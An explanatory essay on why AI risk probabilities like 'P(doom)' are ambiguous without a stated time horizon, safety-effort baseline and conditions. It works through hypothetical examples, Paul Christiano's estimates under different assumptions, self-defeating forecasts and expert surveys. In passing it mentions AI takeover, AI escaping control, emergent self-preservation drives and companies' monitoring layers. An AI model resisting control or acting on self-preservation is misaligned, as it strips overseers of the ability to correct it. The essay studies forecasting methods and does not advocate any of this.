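# Unstated baselines and time horizons in AI risk probability questions

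## What an AI risk question needs to specify

An AI risk probability is someone's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster. Researchers collect these estimates in surveys and forecasting tournaments, journalists ask for them in interviews, and people who work on AI volunteer them on social media. The question is often as short as "What is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe?" An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

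A respondent asked only for the probability of an AI catastrophe has to make three choices before answering. The first is a time horizon, since a catastrophe by 2030 is less likely than one at any time in the next thousand years. The second is whether to assume that governments and AI companies keep treating the danger as they do today, or to count the laws and research that the respondent expects a growing danger to provoke. The third is whether to assume that somebody builds an AI capable of such damage, or to lower the estimate for the chance that nobody does. Respondents can easily make these choices without noticing, and a percentage alone doesn't show which ones they made.

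P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, usually given without a date or an assumption about safety effort. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) listed some of the things people mean by it, including the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200. Other readings on his list assume that superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ) already exists, and give the chance that everyone dies soon afterwards. King put the number of further readings at about ten. People using different readings also have different facts to argue about. For example, whether today's language models can lead to AGI at all matters a great deal when estimating the risk over the next ten years, but hardly at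 all when assuming that AGI is already here.

### Probability as a degree of belief

AI risk estimates are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something given their evidence, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay against P(doom), contrasts them with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation, but there are no such records for checking a subjective probability. Bets are one traditional way to give such a probability meaning. Someone who is 80% sure of a claim should pay up to $80 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim proves true. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die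 out, so the main remaining constraint on a person's extinction estimate is that it must be consistent with their other probabilities.

Cosmos Institute concludes that P(doom) cannot be wrong about the world and so carries no information about it. Its essay compares AI researchers to cardiologists who see the same scans but estimate a patient's risk of heart failure at anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, with no settlement date on which anyone could test the estimates. Part of this criticism holds however the question is worded, because a single outcome, good or bad, cannot show that 30% was the wrong number. But the cardiologists are all answering the same question, while people who state a P(doom) may be answering many different ones. An estimate that specifies a date also has a settlement date, though someone would have to survive to check the outcome.

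Elicitation means asking people for probabilities by a planned procedure. Much of the planning goes into wording the questions, which often ask for a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Mathematicians write this as P(A | B) and define it as the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. Suppose a householder thinks the river has a 10% chance of bursting its banks this winter, and that if it does, her house has a 60% chance of flooding. If water can get in no other way, her probability of a flood is 10% × 60%, or 6%. She would answer 6% if asked whether her house will flood, but 60% if asked whether it will flood given that the river bursts its banks. Both answers reflect the same beliefs, and the second doesn't imply that she expects the river to burst its banks.

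### The four slots

A complete question has the form

P(event by date *T* | baseline *B*, earlier events *C*)

or, in words, the probability that the event happens by the date, supposing a certain level of safety effort and supposing that certain things have already happened. The householder's question has the same slots. The event might be water in the cellar or water in the living room. The date might be the end of winter or the end of her mortgage. The baseline might be the present flood wall or the higher one that the town has promised. The earlier event is the river bursting its banks.

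An AI risk question needs to define its event more precisely than the word "doom" does. A commenter on King's post imagined Alice and Bob, who both expect AI to take control away from humanity but are not very worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts loss of control as doom and gives 90%. Bob counts only extinction, gives 5%, and remarks that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in charge. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, combined both outcomes in one question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the wording covered extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that half of the respondents gave 5% or more. Other question writers set a threshold of deaths, such as a tenth of the world's population. The same person can give very different answers under these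 definitions. Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but leave a few thousand alive can honestly give 0% for extinction and a high probability for passing the death threshold.

The event considered below is an existential catastrophe caused by AI, except where a source uses a different one. Keeping the event fixed makes it easier to see what the other parts of the question do.

An AI risk question needs to specify a time horizon, the period within which the event must happen to count. The horizon may be set by a calendar date, a number of years, or a period after some milestone, or it may have no limit. With everything else fixed, a longer horizon cannot lower the probability, because a catastrophe before 2040 is also a catastrophe before 2100.

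The baseline is the level of safety effort and regulation that an estimate assumes. An all-things-considered estimate is a probability for the world as the respondent expects it to go, including whatever people will do to reduce the risk. A no-added-effort estimate assumes that effort to reduce the risk does not rise above a stated level, often today's. One person's two estimates can differ widely, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has published different figures for differently worded questions. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that people trade P(doom) figures like star signs when they should ask for "action-conditional doom", a probability tied to what people do. He would rather ask for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. Readers replied that he had not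 specified whose policy he meant, or whether "prevent" meant a remaining risk of 10%, 1% or zero.

The same post recommends separating the risk of building superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. One commenter objected that the first number could greatly overstate the real danger, because developers will be using other techniques by the time they build superintelligence, and that readers would quote it as a forecast anyway. Labeling the number with its assumptions seems a better response to this objection than not asking for it.

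The last thing to specify is the condition, which is what the respondent should assume has already happened, such as the arrival of AGI. Risk modellers use such conditions repeatedly, as in Joseph Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI, which is a chain of conditional steps. The condition needs a definition as much as the event does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI for respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. That is a much higher bar than matching people at most cognitive work, so a probability "given AGI" may differ between the two definitions.

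Two hypothetical respondents, Mara and Tom, show how an answer depends on what the question specifies. Mara gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2050. If it does, she puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 10% with the safety effort she expects, and at 30% if nobody adds to today's effort. Tom gives AGI only a 15% chance of arriving by 2050. If it does, he puts the chance of a catastrophe at 40% and thinks extra safety effort would make no difference. Both think that only AGI could cause the catastrophe, and that safety effort does not affect when AGI arrives.

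| Reading of "by 2050" | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| All-things-considered, nothing taken as given | 6% | 6% |
| No added effort, nothing taken as given | 18% | 6% |
| All-things-considered, given AGI by 2050 | 10% | 40% |
| No added effort, given AGI by 2050 | 30% | 40% |

Mara can give any number from 6% to 30%, depending on how she reads the question, without changing any of her beliefs. On the first reading, she and Tom give the same number, although they disagree about when AGI will come, how dangerous it is and whether safety work helps.

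In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted by CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His estimate includes an event and a time horizon but no baseline or earlier events, so he probably meant the world as he expects it to go. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, introduced the figure with the words "without proper safeguards", which are not in the post. Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, introduced it by describing a future in which AI becomes far more capable and researchers fail to control it.

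Those additions can change the size of the claim. Suppose Hubinger thinks extinction would follow only from a failure of control, and puts the chance of such a failure at one half. Then more than 10% overall implies more than 20% given failure. If the 10% were already conditional on failure, the overall risk could be as low as 5%. The time horizon also varied. Hubinger was endorsing a post by Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and who had written of AI killing everyone "by the end of the decade". That leaves about four years, while Hubinger's own phrase allows ten.

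### Why people's answers differ

People answer the same AI risk question differently for three reasons. They have different beliefs about AI, they interpret the question differently, and their own answers vary from day to day. The same person may say 10% on Friday and 15% on Tuesday without having learned anything in between. Only the difference in beliefs is disagreement about AI. If two people's answers differ only because one was thinking of 2040 and the other of 2100, the difference disappears once they agree on a date.

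A rough model keeps the three apart. Put the answers on a scale such as log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Then treat each answer as the sum of a belief, a shift due to the person's reading, and noise:

answer = belief + reading + noise

If belief, reading of the question, and noise vary independently, the variance of the answers is the sum of their variances. A researcher can estimate the noise by asking the same people the same question twice, and can reduce the variation in reading by filling in all four slots, which leaves mostly belief. But independence is doubtful. People already alarmed about AI may be more likely to assume "if we carry on like this" when a question doesn't specify, which would raise their estimates further and make the camps' beliefs look further apart than they are.

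Differences in wording explain only part of the spread in estimates. Field cites two researchers, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. No reasonable choice of date would close that gap. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, expects future systems to have no goals of their own, and thinks people can switch off an AI that misbehaves. The other sees AI as an agent that may escape control and expects drives for self-preservation to emerge. On a five-point scale of agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. The statement involves no date or probability, so different time horizons cannot explain this difference. The comparison between professions is shaky because only about one in ten of the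 people Field emailed replied, and only about ten respondents (9%) were safety researchers. The finding that there are two clusters looks firmer because it rests on the pattern across all the answers.

In these debates, the evidence about noise is mostly testimony. Yudkowsky thinks most people lack the calibration training to give a meaningful P(doom). Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, told an interviewer that he would not give one because he was not particularly confident in his answer. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* advises most people to offer a range.

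### What a blank slot does to the people who use the number

A bare number may be good enough to open a conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that an AI developer who answers "less than 1%" probably needs to hear the basic arguments, while one who answers 80% is ready to discuss what to do. The essay concedes that the number helps little when both people already know the field. Even this quick sorting can go wrong, because a person can hold 0.5% for the next five years and 50% for the next two centuries, and their answer then depends on which period they assume the question covers.

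People also use these numbers outside conversation. Cosmos Institute notes that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, used subjective probabilities to weigh AI risk against global health and farm animal welfare. Survey readers who don't know which question the respondents had in mind will tend to read all the variation in answers as disagreement about AI, or, with people like Mara and Tom, read a shared 6% as agreement. A risk modeller is more likely to count the chance of AGI twice. If a model treats Mara's 6% as the risk given AGI and multiplies it by her 60% for AGI, the result is 3.6%, which doesn't match anyone's estimate.

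Policymakers face a worse version of this problem because their own decisions are part of the baseline. A low all-things-considered estimate may be low because the respondent expects strict regulation, and a minister who reads it as the risk of doing nothing may decide that regulation is unnecessary. High estimates can mislead in the same way. *In partial defence of p(doom)* puts the risk at around 80% and attributes most of the other 20% to the chance that the US government stops anyone from building superintelligence before people know how to do it safely. If, say, 15 of those 20 points depend on the government acting, the risk without such action is 80 out of 85, or about 94%.

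## Choosing the level of safety effort to assume

Removing the government's expected help raised one 80% estimate to 94%, a calculation that was possible only because it specified how much help to remove. A question writer's choice of baseline likewise specifies how much safety effort to assume. The five main options range from a world where nobody tries to make AI safe to the world the respondent actually expects.

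### Five baselines and the decisions they serve

A respondent who assumes no safety effort imagines that companies, governments and researchers never do anything to prevent an AI catastrophe. The answer is an estimate of how dangerous the technology would be if everyone ignored the danger. Two researchers can use this baseline to find out whether they disagree about the technology or about how people will respond to it, because their different expectations about laws and research budgets no longer affect their answers.

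One baseline holds safety effort at today's level. In a common version, business as usual, existing practices continue and nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards. This baseline suits a warning about where the present course leads. But "today's level" needs a unit, because it could mean a number of dollars or a ratio to what companies spend on making AI more capable. Suppose AI companies spend $1 on safety for every $50 they spend on capability, and capability spending then triples. The companies could keep the safety budget at the same number of dollars, which would lower the ratio to $1 for every $150, or triple the budget to preserve the ratio. Knowledge will still grow if effort stays at today's level, because researchers who work at today's pace for ten years will learn something.

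A narrower assumption is that one group does no additional safety work while everyone else responds to the danger as they otherwise would. *Why AI risk might be solved*, an issue of a newsletter on AI alignment, considers a future without additional work by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. One of its reasons for optimism is that machine-learning researchers in general will try to fix the problem as evidence of it builds up. Donors and students choosing a career need this baseline because they control only their own contribution. If other people would do most of a group's work in its absence, the risk may be almost the same without that group.

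A stated policy package is a specific set of measures, such as a license for training any very large model and an outside audit before its release. Legislators can use estimates that assume such a package to compare bills, provided that everyone has the same measures in mind. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They described one scenario only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

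An all-things-considered estimate is the right one for deciding how worried to be. Someone who cannot affect the outcome and wants to know whether to make plans for 2050 needs an estimate that accounts for the laws they expect governments to pass.

Working out what an intervention is worth takes two estimates, one with it and one without. Suppose the householder's 10% chance that the river bursts its banks assumed the present flood wall, and that the higher wall would cut it to 2%. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the town will finish the higher wall before winter. Her all-things-considered probability is then

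0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

and she should use the 4% when she decides how much insurance to buy. The town council should compare 10% with 2%, which makes the wall worth 8 percentage points. If the council borrows her 4% and treats it as the risk without the wall, the wall seems to be worth only 2 points.

The two estimates should also differ only in what the decision would change. The gap between an estimate that assumes no safety effort and an all-things-considered estimate is the amount by which everyone's efforts combined are expected to reduce the risk. A foundation with $10 million to spend would learn little from that gap, because its decision affects only a small part of the total effort.

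### One person's answers on several baselines

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, published estimates in 2023 because people kept confusing his answers to different questions. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows how they add up. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7 for takeover by the smarter systems those AIs build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, with 11 points for deaths from a takeover and 9 for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. His highest estimate was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. It combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other failures such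 as a permanent dystopia.

A reader asked whether the numbers accounted for attempts at prevention. Christiano answered that they were all-things-considered estimates, which factored in that people will do their best. He then gave another commenter figures for takeover under other baselines.

| Safety effort assumed | Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic efforts | Any AI takeover | 22% |
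| Realistic efforts | Takeover by AI that humans build | 15% |
| No policy effort | AI takeover | About 50% |
| No effort to avoid takeover | Takeover by AI that humans build | About 50% |
| No effort, continued indefinitely | Eventual takeover, if nothing else goes wrong first | 80–90% |

He began by comparing 50% with 22%. He was somewhat optimistic even without any policy, because companies might solve the problem just to make a good product or because their staff and leaders cared a little about the danger. In this scenario, police forces and armies would still buy AI and use it to enforce the law, but legislatures would not pass a batch of new laws against AI. He then corrected himself, saying his view was more like 50% for takeover by human-built AI, against 15% unconditionally. The 50% now assumed no effort to avoid takeover, rather than no policy effort.

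The correction matters to anyone using these figures to estimate the value of safety effort. Going from 22% to 50% roughly doubles the risk, while going from 15% to 50% more than triples it. Comparing 15% with 50% is better because both figures refer to the same event. Comparing 22% with 80–90% mixes several changes, since the higher range assumes that the absence of effort continues indefinitely and that no other disaster comes first.

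Christiano asked readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. That swing is about as large as the gap between 22% and 50%. But on a gloomy day he would probably give higher answers for every baseline, so the order of the figures is more reliable than any one of them. He also said that only the 15% had much to do with his work.

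Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent counterfactual. He found it hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation, and called the unclear meaning of his own conditional number a pretty serious ambiguity. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he helped invent, illustrates the difficulty. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. It is a way of making AI do what people want, but it also made ChatGPT possible as a product. A respondent who assumes no safety effort must decide whether to remove this technique, and with it much of the industry that creates the risk. The assumption becomes stranger over long periods, because people would have to keep ignoring the danger while AI systems misbehaved in front of them.

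Christiano could more easily answer another commenter, who asked how much more pessimistic he would be if every alignment researcher quit tomorrow and nobody replaced them. He replied that his predictions had little to do with any alignment research then under way and depended more on how hard the problem would prove to be, for example on whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly.

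The commenter in the original exchange had put the risk at 95% or more without a societal shift or an effective intervention. After Christiano offered his 50%, the commenter explained that the 95% assumed whatever people tried would be insufficient for the size of the danger, not that there would be no policy at all. On this reading, the required effort grows with the danger. If a small team could secretly build superintelligence on a few graphics chips, even drastic laws might not be enough, while a milder problem might need only modest safeguards.

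An estimate that assumes safety effort will fall short of what is needed to prevent catastrophe is bound to be high. It isn't quite 100%, since humanity might survive through luck, though the commenter thought that very unlikely. Christiano believed that the gap between his 50% and the commenter's 95% reflected a real disagreement, and he was probably right, since he saw no good case for confidence that the problem would be hard to fix. But part of the gap comes from their different baselines, because Christiano made an assumption about what people would do, while the commenter assumed that it wouldn't be enough.

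Christiano's later statements also need to be read with the assumed level of safety effort in mind. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he told an audience in Toronto that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes this remark without a baseline. In the lectures, which did give a baseline, Christiano put takeover at about a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano, 2026). Infobae reports that he expects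 the true figure to be much lower than a coin flip because the industry will not go at full speed.

He gave figures of 15% and about 50% in both 2023 and 2026, but the matching numbers don't show that his views stayed the same. The 15% from 2023 had no deadline, while the 15% from 2026 covers only three years, which is far more alarming. For the figures near 50%, he supposed in 2023 that nobody tried to avoid takeover, and in 2026 that everyone built AI as fast as possible. These conditions are different because a company can race while spending heavily on safety, or move slowly and spend nothing on it.

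### When a warning passes for a forecast

People often say "this will end in disaster" when they mean "this will end in disaster unless we act". In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) treats this confusion as one cause of sleepwalk bias, his term for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a bad outcome. His examples include Marx, who predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, and forecasts of chaos from the Y2K bug, a fault in how older software stored dates. Schubert thinks most of these disasters could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent them.

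The other cause he suggests is that extending a trend takes less thought than working out how people will try to stop it. Both causes make estimates more pessimistic. A warning is a no-added-effort estimate, while a prediction in Schubert's sense, what the speaker would bet on, is an all-things-considered estimate. Someone who treats a warning as a prediction therefore makes a forecast that is too pessimistic. Schubert concludes that if people who study existential risk share sleepwalk bias, they have some reason to worry less. He adds that they have thought about the subject for a long time and may have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected.

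One reader replied with examples of disasters that nobody stopped. The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month, and diplomats still failed to prevent the war. The crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats and sent many away with empty seats. In 2008 traders took reckless risks because they believed the authorities had tamed the business cycle. Schubert answered that he had never denied that people sleepwalk into disasters. He claimed that people expect it more often than it happens. A list of failures therefore refutes him only if observers at the time had wrongly expected someone to act.

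Counting how a fair sample of past warnings turned out could settle the matter. Another commenter proposed this but admitted that it would be hard to do. Without such a sample, both sides are choosing cases whose outcomes they already know. Even a fair sample would include no human extinctions, because every recorded disaster left someone to record it. The cases are also hard to classify. A reader who wanted to support Schubert cited Thomas Malthus as having wrongly predicted famine. Someone else objected that Malthus had said food would run out only if population grew without limit. On that reading, his is another warning that later readers mistook for a forecast.

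Perhaps most usefully, Schubert lists circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely. People may fail to act if a disaster comes too fast, if they can't see it coming, or if voters have more immediate concerns. They may also fail because of conflicts, because each party leaves the work to the others, or because the problem is technically harder than it looked. Schubert suspects that forecasters pay too little attention to these differences and assume a similar amount of sleepwalking everywhere. AI could meet several of these conditions. According to Infobae, Christiano complained in Toronto that companies hold the key information, which makes the danger harder for outsiders to see. Competition also gives each company a reason not to slow down. An all-things-considered estimate should therefore include a specific judgment about how people will respond to AI, rather than a general belief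 that people muddle through or that they never do.

### Forecasts that change the response they predict

A published forecast can affect how much people do about the risk. If a high estimate of climate damage leads policymakers to cut emissions, the damage will be smaller than estimated, and if a low estimate reassures them, the damage may be larger. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this puts climate scientists in a difficult position, because a forecast that accounts for new policy may reduce the worry that would lead to that policy. The essay offers this to explain why scientists often sound more alarming in the media than in their papers.

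A forecast can be accurate even if publishing it changes the risk. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a warning, and each percentage point in an official forecast prompts enough action to cut the risk by half a point. A forecast of 60% would lower the risk to 30%, so it would be too high. A forecast of 20% would lower the risk only to 50%, so it would be too low. A forecast of 40% would be accurate, because it would lower the risk to 40%. A commenter on the essay pointed out that such a stable forecast, called a fixed point, always exists if the true risk changes continuously with the published number, even when someone forecasts many numbers at once.

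There may be no fixed point if the risk jumps suddenly as the forecast changes. For example, a government might act whenever the official forecast is 30% or more, and the risk might be 10% if it acts and 50% if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% or more would then make the risk 10%, and a lower forecast would make it 50%, so no published forecast could be right. The commenter regarded such cases as pathological. They may be more common in policy than in nature, since laws often contain thresholds, but forecasters usually have some doubt about whether a government will act at its own threshold, and that doubt smooths out the jump.

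Giving two conditional forecasts avoids the problem that a forecast can change the response it assumes. "10% if the government acts and 50% if it doesn't" stays true whether or not the forecast prompts the government to act. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends this format, and suggests that at least some of the spread in AI risk estimates comes from people assuming different responses without saying so. Most individual estimates are too obscure to affect the response, so the problem matters mainly for official reports and prominent surveys.

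### Supposing a weak response, or learning of one

Conditioning on the response creates another ambiguity, because people's efforts depend on how dangerous the problem appears. Suppose that preventing an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be hard or easy. Hard problems produce frightening incidents, so a strong response follows with probability 0.8 if the problem is hard and 0.2 if it is easy.

| Problem | Response | Chance of this combination | Chance of catastrophe if it occurs |
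|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Strong | 40% | 30% |
| Hard | Weak | 10% | 90% |
| Easy | Strong | 10% | 2% |
| Easy | Weak | 40% | 10% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives the all-things-considered estimate:

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.252

or about 25%.

Now suppose that something imposes a weak response whatever the problem is like. Perhaps a treaty forbids governments to regulate AI. The treaty tells nobody anything about the problem, which still has an equal chance of being hard or easy, so the risk is

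0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

or 50%.

Suppose instead that there is no treaty, and that a traveler from the future reports only that the response was weak. A weak response is four times as likely when the problem is easy, so the report is good news about the problem. The chance that it is hard falls from 50% to 20%, and the risk becomes

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

or 26%.

A respondent who is asked for the risk "assuming no extra effort" could therefore answer 50% or 26% with the same beliefs. P(catastrophe | weak response) is the 26%, because ordinary conditional probability treats the weak response as something one has learned. Researchers who study cause and effect write the 50% as P(catastrophe | do(weak response)), where "do" means that someone has set the response from outside. The commenter who supposed that safety effort would prove insufficient was imagining something like the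 row with a hard problem and a weak response, where the risk is 90%.

The difference is largest for someone who wants to know whether a strong response is worth having. Imposing one gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 16%, which is 34 points lower than under the treaty. Learning that the response was strong gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 24%, which is less than 2 points below the 26%. A minister who compared the 24% with the 26% would conclude that safety policy does almost nothing. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards because they were sicker when they arrived.

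Learning that the response is weak can also be evidence of higher risk. Perhaps the danger of hard problems stays hidden until the end, so people respond strongly to easy problems and weakly to hard ones. Swapping the 0.8 and the 0.2 raises the all-things-considered estimate to 41% and the risk after learning of a weak response to 74%. The risk if we impose a weak response stays at 50%, because it doesn't depend on how people would have responded otherwise.

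For most policy questions the imposed version is the useful one, and a writer can ask for it by adding "Suppose that, however dangerous AI turns out to be, nobody does more about it than they do today." To ask for the other version, a writer can use "Suppose you learn in 2040 that nobody did more about it than they do today." The imposed version is also harder to imagine, because the respondent has to picture governments not responding to incidents that would normally make them act. Christiano had this difficulty with "no effort".

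### Why a baseline needs a date

The meaning of "today" and "existing practices" also changes over time. In the first round of their survey, in September 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to suppose that organizations and governments "continue existing practices without implementing additional AI-specific mitigations". In December 2026, the same words would refer to the practices in place then, including any mitigations adopted since the first round.

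The clearest change is in Europe's rules. In September 2025, the European Union's AI Act already imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of the most advanced models must address catastrophic risks, including loss of control and help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency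 requirements* (2026).

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29, 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports deadlines that the White House announced in early December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

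Because of these changes, respondents have to decide for themselves what "existing practices" covers. In September 2025 the EU's enforcement powers didn't yet apply, but the law had already set the date when they would. One expert could count enforcement as part of existing law, while another could count the first fine as a new safeguard. The accord raises the same problem in December 2026, because an auditor a company has promised to hire by the end of the month is not yet part of its practice. Voluntary promises can also lapse, so respondents have to decide whether business as usual assumes that companies keep them.

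Many respondents won't know what existing practice is. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, collected in early 2026. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged no AI risks, and the paper estimates the same for 62% of the largest 1,000. Companies can manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing, so the study doesn't measure safety effort directly. The sample also omits several developers of the most capable models because their shares don't trade publicly. If practice is this hard to observe, two experts told to hold it constant may assume different levels of safety effort.

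A moving baseline can produce a trend in survey results even when nobody has changed their mind. Mara, one of the two hypothetical respondents, put the risk given AGI by 2050 at 10% with the safety effort she expects, and at 30% if nobody adds to today's effort. Suppose that a year later governments and companies have done some of what she expected, and she thinks the risk would be 25% if they stopped there. Her estimate assuming no added effort has fallen by 5 points, but her overall estimate is still 10% because she had already counted on those measures. A newspaper comparing two surveys that assumed no added effort might report that experts are growing less worried about AI.

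Specifying a date prevents this. If the question in both years refers to "the laws and company practices in force on December 1, 2026", Mara should answer 30% each time unless her beliefs about AI have changed. The writer should also state whether to assume that measures already scheduled for later take effect. Otherwise, some respondents will include the auditors due at the end of that month and others will not.

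## How much the assumed safety effort changes the answers

Christiano's estimates of the probability of an AI takeover, 22% with policy effort and roughly 50% without it, are one person's rough figures. Surveys can show whether the baseline changes other people's answers as much, especially when the same respondents answer under more than one baseline.

### The same experts under two scenarios

The best evidence comes from Saeri and colleagues' expert survey. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts estimated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk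 ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause in the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a much lower bar than existential catastrophe. The experts did this once for "Business as Usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for "Pragmatic Mitigations", in which organizations and governments "make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address AI risks".

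| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, Business as Usual | Chance of catastrophic harm, Pragmatic Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapon design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

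The second scenario cut the experts' average estimates by 40% to 60%, so an expert's answer to "How likely is catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030?" could halve or double depending on the safety effort they assumed.

In the study, 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe under Business as Usual, but only five did under Pragmatic Mitigations. This makes the effect look bigger than it is, because the count depends on the cutoff. All 24 risks stayed above 5% even with mitigations, so a 5% cutoff would have shown no change. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, with no special meaning as a threshold.

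The choice of scenario also affects which risks look most urgent. Concentration of power and competitive dynamics are less than 2 points apart under Business as Usual and about 4 points apart with mitigations, so a government choosing between them might treat them as equals in the first case but not in the second. The largest falls were among risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that high estimates may have more room to fall. The results are consistent with all three explanations, so a large fall doesn't prove that experts consider a risk easy to fix.

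Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, although this let experts imagine different policies. A more specific description, such as a percentage of GDP spent on safety, might have anchored experts on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. It would also have built in assumptions about future policy that experts could reasonably dispute. Six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic, near-term measures, as the researchers intended.

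The written comments show that experts interpreted the scenario differently. An expert on toxic content imagined better safety filters, labels on synthetic media, pressure from advertisers and targeted enforcement against harassment. An expert on discrimination listed bias audits, human oversight and basic regulatory compliance, but allowed that companies might evade them under competitive pressure. Both answers fit the scenario, in which people would make efforts that might or might not work. Some of the variation under Pragmatic Mitigations is therefore disagreement about how well governments enforce rules.

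Each estimate assumes that its scenario happens. The study did not ask how likely each scenario was, so a reader who wants an overall forecast has to supply those probabilities. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely and ruled out anything else would put the risk from dangerous capabilities at about 17%. But the real response could be weaker than Business as Usual, if governments repealed existing rules, or stronger than Pragmatic Mitigations, if a disaster prompted drastic laws.

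### Naming the safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about specific safeguards in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists chosen for a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

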